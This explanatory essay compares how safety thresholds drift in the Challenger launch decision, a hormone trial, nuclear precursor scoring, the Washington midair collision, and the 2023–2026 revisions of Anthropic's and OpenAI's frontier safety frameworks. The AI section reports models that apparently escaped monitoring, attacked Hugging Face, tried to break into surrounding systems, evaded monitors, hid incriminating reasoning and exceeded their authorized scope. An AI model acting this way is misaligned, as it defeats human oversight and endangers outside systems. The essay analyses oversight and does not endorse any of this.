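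Telling superiors would have helped but might not have been enough. In March 1983, NASA had waived its requirement that critical systems survive a single failure, so that the shuttle could fly with a joint that had no dependable backup. Headquarters approved that waiver less than a week before a launch. The manager who had approved it one level down testified that he thought the second ring would work most of the time. In August 1985, headquarters received a detailed briefing on O-ring erosion that recommended continuing to fly. The commission judged that this briefing contained enough information to require a fix before the next launch.

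Repeated waivers can look like repeated checks, but they add little protection if each review relies on earlier ones. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of recognizing a danger and refusing to proceed. If six reviews are independent, all six would approve about 12 percent of the time. If the later reviews adopt the reasoning of the first, all six would approve 70 percent of the time. NASA's reviews were closer to the second case because each relied on the conclusions of earlier ones.

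A waiver is easier to defend if it expires after one use, comes from someone who is not responsible for the schedule, and states what engineers should see next if its reasoning is sound. Marshall had blamed the April 1985 failure on a weak leak test and raised the test pressure to make sure the primary ring could seal. Gas got past primary nozzle rings again on at least two of the six later flights, and the higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty, which exposed the rings to more erosion. A waiver that had listed gas getting past the primary ring as a reason to stop would have lapsed in November 1985.

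### The reversed burden of proof

In a teleconference on January 27, 1986, the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying with the joints colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Mulloy disputed their reasoning, and a senior Marshall engineer, George Hardy, said he was appalled by it. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended launch. The commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

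Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, later explained that the company was used to proving to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night it tried to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. There had been too few cold flights to prove this, so requiring proof decided the matter in favor of launching.

Mulloy's complaint that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion "on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights, was partly fair. A rule that appears at the last minute can be an overreaction, and the people it inconveniences will suspect that it is, which is a reason to write the rule earlier. NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature, so Mulloy could argue that a cold launch required no waiver.

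The hormone trial's plan set the burden of proof years before anyone had a result to defend. Stopping the trial for harm required less evidence than stopping it for benefit, and nobody had to prove that the pill would injure a particular woman.

### Whether people can measure the danger

Breast cancer suited a numerical stopping rule because doctors could confirm cases from pathology reports without knowing which pill a woman took, and the placebo group showed how many cases to expect without the hormones. Engineers could measure O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch, but only after a flight, and the depth of erosion was an imperfect guide to whether a cold ring would seal at the next ignition.

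Poor measurement only partly explains the failure at NASA. The program had a numerical limit of 0.090 inches and saw it exceeded. It also had temperature data that it did not use well. On the night before the launch, managers compared only flights with damage and saw no pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights as a kind of control group and found damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones less than 1 percent of the time. That figure makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, since the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data.

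A precise criterion can also measure the wrong thing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued that NASA had qualified the motor only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald pointed out that such a large mass of propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold, so the booster could meet the limit while its joints froze. AI developers run a similar risk when they tie safeguards to a test score.

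### Unforeseen anomalies and gaming

Critics of fixed criteria object that nobody can set a limit for a danger they haven't imagined. The hormone trial ran into this problem early. Its designers expected the pill to protect the heart and assumed that any early differences would be chance, so their score gave less weight to the period when heart attacks, strokes and blood clots began to rise. In 1998 another trial reported similar early harm. The board asked for a second score that counted all events equally, and in 2000 and 2001 had participants warned, although no disease had crossed its stopping boundary.

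The board didn't assume that a trial was safe because it hadn't crossed a stopping limit. In a parallel trial of estrogen alone, stroke was close to its limit by late 2003 but had not reached it, and the members could not agree on whether to continue. The institute convened another committee and stopped that trial in February 2004, citing the risk of stroke and the lack of any benefit to the heart. A stopping rule can therefore set the latest point at which an organization must act while leaving it free to act sooner. But stopping early can also cut short the study of a benefit. Women who took estrogen alone had fewer breast cancers over the long term.

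Gaming is harder to prevent, because people who know the limit can adjust the measurement, the definition or the record. Mulloy told the commission that the rings had a safety factor of two and a half. He had compared the worst erosion seen in a field joint, one of the joints between booster segments, with the deepest cut at which a ring had sealed in a test. Earlier reviews had compared the calculated maximum erosion with a different test and found a margin of about 5 percent. Both calculations used real data, and without a rule on which comparison counted, he could choose the one that gave the larger margin.

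The trial's statisticians limited this freedom by fixing the contents of the global index in advance, so that nobody could later add or drop diseases to suit the results. When the early heart data surprised them, they added the second score but kept the planned one. They rejected proposals to redefine the outcomes because the case for doing so came mostly from the trial's own data. If an organization keeps using the old measure alongside the new one when it revises a criterion, a later reviewer can see whether the change allowed something that the original would have stopped.

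## Risk thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have usually replaced their old criteria, whereas the hormone trial's statisticians kept their original score after finding a weakness in it and added a second score. Anthropic issued nine versions of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026.

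A revision can correct a bad guess or raise the alarm threshold just as a model approaches it. The two are easier to tell apart with information on how close the company's models were to the old threshold when the wording changed, who approved the change and what reason the company published.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first proposed policies of this kind and also compares them. The latest edition of its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, came out in December 2025, according to METR's *Updates*. It predates both Anthropic's largest revision of its policy and the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest risk level. When Anthropic (2026) announced that revision in February, it described the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted as broadly similar to its own.

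### Anthropic's first thresholds

In September 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still summarized the pledge that way. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered its existing models. ASL-3 was stricter and was meant mainly to keep people from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, or from stealing the model. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet say what safeguards models several generations away would need.

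Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog for every version. Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024, before any of its models had reached a threshold for ASL-3. Under the original policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 made this ability a checkpoint that leads only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger so that some threshold would be in place while it learned more about the threats. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance because the best tests changed too often. The new version required staff to argue that a model was safely below each threshold.

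Some of these changes followed requirements that Anthropic had missed. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls from the first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months.
- It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without revising the policy. Version 2.0 removed the ambiguity about whether it could.
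- In one domain, its tests could not establish the required safety margin, which was a sixfold increase in scale. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed margin.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic began to track such gaps.

NASA managers also responded to a breached limit by accepting a looser one. But Anthropic's three-day delay in testing was trivial, rushed tests can be worse than late ones, and Anthropic disclosed the shortfalls itself. Its defense is weaker on the question of risk, because Anthropic alone judged that the shortfalls had posed minimal risk.

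Anthropic made the next two revisions as it prepared to use ASL-3 for the first time, in May 2025. Version 2.1, of March 31, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct levels. But the promise had helped guard against drift, because it required the company to write each test before a product depended on the result.

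Version 2.2, of May 14, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main weapons threat came from large numbers of outside users getting around a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. Leveson and Katz asked anyone relaxing a requirement for this kind of specific argument about how harm would occur. But Anthropic narrowed the standard in the month it first had to comply, and its explanation does not show whether it could have met the wider standard.

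The policy still influenced what Anthropic did. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards even though it was unsure whether its models had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much like the one its policy required for models above the threshold. Two weeks later, it issued version 3.0 of the policy.

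Anthropic no longer promises to stop whenever its own safeguards fall short. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to delay only in certain competitive situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
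| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds the rivals' reduction of risk |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, or nobody knows how good they are | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. But commercial pressure would be greatest in the last situation in the table.

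Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, since a model could come close to one without anyone being able to show that the model had crossed it. Second, governments had acted slowly, and politics had turned toward competitiveness. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

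In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened and says it wanted to prepare for it.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Which side is right depends on what the pledge was for. If it was meant to reduce the total risk from AI, a pause that only hands the lead to a careless rival could defeat that purpose. But if Anthropic made the pledge so that employees, customers and governments could predict what it would do under pressure, dropping it before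 the pressure arrived did lasting damage, because people now have reason to discount the next pledge too. Anthropic's argument is also hard to test, since nobody can observe what rivals would have done during a pause that never happened.

Version 3.0 added reporting duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Outside reviewers must examine some of these reports. The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Anthropic also says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it, a rule that directly addresses the danger of drift.

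Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The same two executives normally decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic's rules therefore do not let executives make this kind of decision without the board's knowledge, whereas Mulloy could waive the shuttle's launch constraint without his superiors knowing.

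### Three rewordings in under five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The other three revisions changed the wording of thresholds.

In its threshold for the automation of AI research, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean that AI progress itself doubled in speed or that researchers became twice as productive. Version 3.1, of April 2, specified the first meaning, which is harder to meet because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged in the changelog that it involved "some substantive changes".

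Under version 3.4, of July 8, faster progress crosses the threshold only if the pace is double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose that effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, used to grow ninefold a year. Twice that pace is 81-fold growth a year, because two years of ninefold growth multiply to 81. Now suppose that growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help with research, but with that help it stays at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, since two years of threefold growth multiply to nine, but the threshold isn't crossed because progress is no faster than it used to be.

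Anthropic excludes a steady pace because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is sensible if acceleration is the only danger, but AI accounts for half of the company's progress in this example, and it is unclear how well people can still check the work. A company also meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost.

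The third rewording, version 3.3 of May 26, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic did not explain in its update notes what was wrong with the old wording. Version 3.4 guaranteed fewer staff access to unredacted Risk Reports, going from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Other cleared staff receive a lightly redacted version.

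### OpenAI's Critical level and its rival clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs safeguards before release. Critical means that a model could create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards during development as well. For all Critical capabilities, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

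This second version appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI said it had no Critical models. It removed the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its work, and made AI self-improvement a separate category. It also stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI planned to handle through usage rules and investigations of misuse. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing and noted that the first version had included a Critical level for persuasion. Removing a category has a larger effect than raising its threshold, because no result in that category can then trigger a response.

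The new version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The Decoder reported on this provision in April 2025, shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

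The clause sets the conditions for a waiver in advance, which is better than having managers improvise one before a launch. Its weaknesses are that the least careful rival sets the minimum standard and that OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 posts about Astra.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

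### Whether the July models were Critical

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, several safety advocates argued that the models had already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems." It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

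Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached the Critical level. He added that OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the agents had exploited zero-day flaws but perhaps not the most severe kind, and so might not have covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report instead.

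The framework gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened". Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that an attack satisfied each of five such terms, and treats the terms as independent. The chance that it satisfied all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The reviewer could conclude in good faith that the model had probably not reached the level, even though it had probably met each condition. In practice the terms overlap, which raises the figure, and the second route gives the model another way to qualify. Still, a criterion with many vague terms can easily be met without triggering any response.

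OpenAI had already described a better way to handle such doubt in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, a separate document written to comply with AI laws. The framework repeated the disputed wording and noted that OpenAI had sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that they did. If OpenAI had done the same in July, it would have needed evidence that the models were not Critical, and critics would not have needed to prove that they were.

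OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. It did not specifically mention the other main model in the attack, which it had described in July as unreleased and even more capable. Judging a model less capable can also weaken other defenses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

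OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. Critics claimed that OpenAI had skipped required protections against a model acting deceptively or against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that these applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods. In the framework, long-range autonomy appears in the description of the risk but not as a condition in the list of required safeguards next to it. OpenAI's reading was possible but the less demanding one. Nolan points out that the July agents reportedly worked on their own for days.

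### The Astra decisions

OpenAI applied the same definition much more cautiously to Astra, a model not involved in the Hugging Face attack. On August 7, it said it could not rule out Critical capability and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, described a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

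OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

The evidence for the rating was strong. In expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system, Astra found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. One browser and one operating system are not strictly the "many" critical systems in the definition, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted it in favor of caution. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, describing Astra's abilities to reporters. She left out the phrase about all severity levels that had given OpenAI room for doubt in July.

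It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the rule to halt. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls throughout August, and the largest run had resumed by the time OpenAI formally rated the model Critical. In OpenAI's favor, it acted on suspicion alone and restarted the run only after new safety and security requirements were in place. But the company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still promising that update on August 18, so the old framework applied to the first Critical model.

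OpenAI also did not publish a clear standard for sufficient safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's launch post, *Safety overview* (2026), states what result would have been too poor for release. OpenAI had cited monitoring as one of its safeguards, but *Safety overview* disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to.

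Later in September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This problem concerned the model's behavior rather than the capabilities that the framework's thresholds measure, so OpenAI could stop the release without deciding whether a threshold had moved or been crossed.

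As of late November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers much of what the rewrite was supposed to combine, including containment during research, alignment tests before internal use, and monitoring. OpenAI did not present it under the framework's name.

### Revision or drift

Some of these changes made the rules stricter, and most took effect on the day the company announced them. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object.

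| Date | What changed | Direction | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turned its autonomy trigger into a checkpoint, doubled the test interval and added an AI research threshold | Mostly looser | Same day, with detailed reasons |
| March 2025 | Anthropic added a weapons threshold and dropped the promise to define later tests early | Mixed | Same day, with reasons |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, began tracking self-improvement separately and added the rival clause | Mixed | Same day, with reasons |
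| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security | Looser | Same day, with reasons |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped the pause pledge and added Risk Reports and Roadmaps | Looser on stopping, stricter on reporting | Same day, with detailed reasons |
| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic specified what doubling AI progress means | Looser | Same day, as a clarification |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic gave its trust more power over outside review | Stricter | Same day |
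| May 2026 | Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons | Not stated | Same day, with a one-line reason |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrowed its AI research threshold and the guaranteed readership of full reports | Looser | Reasons in the changelog |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework | Not yet clear | More than three months, with no date set |

The case for revision is strongest where a test had stopped giving useful information. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so a pass no longer shows whether a model is dangerous. Laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Relying only on the old tests would have produced either constant alarms or false reassurance. Anthropic had also acknowledged that its original autonomy trigger was a placeholder, and it changed the trigger before any model came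 close to reaching it. Both changes are consistent with learning, although Anthropic published little of the analysis behind its new view of autonomy.

Version 3.0 differs from the threshold drift that Vaughan's engineers experienced, because Anthropic did not come to see the danger as normal. It kept thresholds but gave up the duty to stop if its safeguards fell short. The revision counts as largely competitive under Barkett and colleagues' test. Anthropic's finding that its thresholds were ambiguous was safety information, but it could equally have supported a wider safety margin.

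Anthropic's two 2026 rewordings of the AI research threshold come closer to drift. Anthropic made both after saying it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. Each rewording made the threshold harder to reach, and neither followed evidence that models near the old threshold were safe. The cause may well have been difficulty with definitions rather than familiarity, but in either case the threshold is now less likely to trigger a warning.

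OpenAI did not change its wording for the Critical threshold between April 2025 and September 2026, so any drift was in how people interpreted it. The silence in July is consistent with drift, but the August decision on Astra suggests the opposite, because OpenAI began to act while it was still uncertain instead of waiting for proof.

Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy and, for most revisions, a marked copy of the changes, so anyone can compare the wording. But the policy does not require Anthropic to report whether its newest model would have crossed the earlier thresholds. Including this in each Risk Report would let readers see when a model had stayed below a threshold only because the definition had changed.

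## Measuring near misses in nuclear power and aviation

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored mishaps at power plants by how close they came to damaging a reactor core, so it can compare new events with old ones. Aviation authorities had no such scale for the airspace around Washington, D.C. Their data recorded thousands of close encounters between airplanes and helicopters before two aircraft collided there in January 2025, but nobody had used the data to raise an alarm.

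### The warning nobody scored

In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance of core damage from the 1977 event at 1 in 1,000, but nobody had calculated that figure before the Three Mile Island accident.

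In 1978, a review committee urged the NRC to analyze real precursors with the methods engineers already used for hypothetical accidents. After Three Mile Island, a special inquiry called for a systematic review of operating experience across the industry. The NRC responded with the Accident Sequence Precursor program, whose analysts also scored past events from as early as 1969. In 1998, the agency's commissioners moved the program to the research office and told staff to keep it independent of licensing, so that the people who license a plant do not score its mishaps.

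### From a plant's report to a score

Plant owners must report certain failures to the NRC. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor, compare each report with a list of warning signs, such as an emergency shutdown with complications, a loss of outside power or a failed safety system. They can also keep any event for further review if they judge from experience that it could have led to core damage. This first screening removes about 85 percent of reports.

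An NRC analyst examines the rest, often starting with a quick worst-case calculation. Because two minor faults can be dangerous if they overlap, the analyst also searches the plant's other reports, going back up to a year, for equipment that was out of action at the same time.

If the event still looks important, the analyst turns to a computer model of that plant. The model contains the events that could start an accident, the systems that should stop it, and the chance that each system fails. The analyst marks the parts that actually failed as failed, leaves the others at their usual chance of failing, and adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in core damage. A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the event qualifies as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

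The score takes one of two forms. After an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already failed. When equipment was broken but no event required it, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

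The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classifies a fault as a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the probability of core damage. If the figure for an event is one in a thousand or more, the NRC classifies it as a significant precursor and reports it to Congress.

### Two pumps, one of them broken

Suppose a plant loses its main cooling once every ten years. Either of two backup pumps can take over, and each fails one time in 100. If both fail, the operators have a last resort that fails one time in 10. During a test, staff find one pump broken and work out that it could not have run at any time in the past three months.

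| Situation | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps work for three months | 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.25 in a million |
| One pump is broken for three months | 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 25 in a million |
| The other pump is also away for repair on 5 of those 91 days | 0.1 × (86/365) × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (5/365) × 0.1 | About 160 in a million |
| Main cooling fails while one pump is broken | 0.01 × 0.1 | 1,000 in a million |

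The broken pump raises the probability a hundredfold. The increase of almost 25 in a million makes the failure a precursor, even though the plant never needed the pump. If the second pump was also out of service for five days, those days account for about 85 percent of the total risk, so analysts look for periods when both are out. If the main cooling had failed while one pump was broken, the event would have been a significant precursor.

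These figures assume that the pumps fail independently. If a maintenance crew damaged the first pump, the same crew may have worked on the second. Raising the second pump's chance of failure from 1 to 10 percent would multiply the score for the three months by ten. The score therefore depends on an analyst's judgment about shared causes as well as on what broke.

The cut-off also varies by plant. For events that could start an accident, the NRC uses one in a million or the score for a permanent loss of normal cooling in the plant's own model, whichever is higher. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), it did not count as a precursor because Waterford's cut-off was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant that July scored 4 in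 a million and did count. The rule keeps routine shutdowns out of the data, but it sets a higher cut-off for plants that are more vulnerable to a loss of normal cooling.

### What the trend test can detect

Each year, NRC staff divide the number of precursors by the number of years of reactor operation to get a rate. They then test whether the rate has changed over the past decade. To do this, they calculate how likely a trend at least as strong as the observed one would be if precursors occurred at random at a constant rate. If that probability is 5 percent or less, they report a trend.

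The report for 2024 found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the program's history. It found no trend in the overall rate, with a *p*-value of 0.6, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong as the one observed about 60 percent of the time. Six years earlier, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) had counted 138 precursors over ten years and found a clear decline. The rate appears to have fallen and then leveled off.

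The NRC takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that plant owners are managing risk effectively and that its own oversight works, but the test cannot show this because it could easily miss a 50 percent increase in the true rate. If the rate had risen by that much between the first five years and the last five, the 74 precursors would divide into about 30 and 44. A simple comparison of the two halves would produce a *z* score of only 1.6, short of the 1.96 needed at the 5 percent level. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, which ties the record for any three-year period, and this did not qualify as a trend either.

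A count also gives a minor precursor the same weight as a severe one, so the NRC also adds up the scores for each year and divides the sum by the years of reactor operation. If a fault lasted several years before anyone found it, its score counts in each full year that it existed. This index also showed no trend from 2015 to 2024 (*p* = 0.7). But two events made up about 65 percent of the total risk in that decade, so a single event can change the index sharply.

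Over longer periods the improvement is too large to be chance. The program has identified 57 significant precursors, excluding Three Mile Island. Of these, 41 happened before 1980, 12 in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and one since then. Some of the decline may come from a change in method, because until 1992 analysts used simpler calculations that the NRC says may have overstated the risk of some events. The agency also thinks its counts of ordinary precursors from the 1970s and 1980s are too low, because the old screening usually excluded failures that left a backup working.

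### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

The one significant precursor since 2000 was at Davis-Besse. In early 2002, workers found that boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten a deep cavity into the steel head of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining there still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. Analysts estimated that this damage, together with two other faults, created a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage. The other faults were a drain that debris could have clogged and pumps that might have failed during a long emergency.

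That score was a good measure of the danger. The NRC calculated that this one event accounted for about 24 percent of the total risk from the 292 precursors of 1999 to 2018, whereas a simple count would have given it one part in 292. But the agency did not issue a preliminary score until September 2004, two and a half years after the discovery, so the score could not have helped prevent the damage.

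Staff had seen warning signs for years. Workers found boric acid on the reactor head during refueling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and by 2000 it was the color of rust. From 1999, boric acid and rust also clogged air filters in the containment building, so staff changed them far more often. The plant had a procedure for removing such deposits and checking the metal underneath, but restarted in 2000 with some of the acid still on the head. The staff had come to see the leaks as a housekeeping problem, a clear case of threshold drift.

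In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors about their inspections. Its staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year, then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. The staff were weighing the risk of cracked nozzles and did not know about the cavity.

The precursor program could not have filled that gap, because it scores only problems that someone has found and reported. Davis-Besse had appeared among the significant precursors six times, more than any other plant, but the latest was in 1985 and none involved corrosion of the head. Hidden faults are common. Of the 90 precursors from 2009 to 2018 that involved faulty equipment or design, 23 had existed for at least ten years before anyone found them, and nine dated to the plant's construction.

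### Close encounters over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

Six weeks later, the board published counts that anyone with access to the same data could have made earlier. FLYING's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* reported more than 15,000 near misses between commercial airplanes and helicopters from October 2021 to December 2024. The board counted 15,214 encounters in which the aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200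 feet vertically.

The larger number is a weak measure of danger because helicopters and airplanes used neighboring routes, and two pilots who can see each other may pass safely at half a mile. People also get used to an event that happens about 13 times a day, much as NASA came to see regular O-ring damage as normal. The 85 closest encounters are a better warning because they occurred only about once every two weeks, and a small error in altitude could have turned some of them into collisions.

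The danger was even plainer from the route itself. The board found that a helicopter at the highest permitted altitude could pass only about 75 feet below an airplane descending toward one of the runways. Anyone could have calculated this from a map and the published altitudes, even if no near miss had ever occurred. The board called the arrangement an "intolerable risk to aviation safety", as FLYING reported, and recommended closing that part of the route to helicopters whenever the runway was in use.

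According to one account, the board blamed poor airspace design and failures of safety management in its final report, and concluded that the weaknesses had been visible in safety data long before the accident.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, had placed the helicopter route there, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. AP (2026) reported that board members were troubled by years of ignored warnings about helicopter traffic. They also criticized the irregular safety reviews of the route and faulted controllers for relying heavily on asking helicopter pilots to keep clear of other aircraft.

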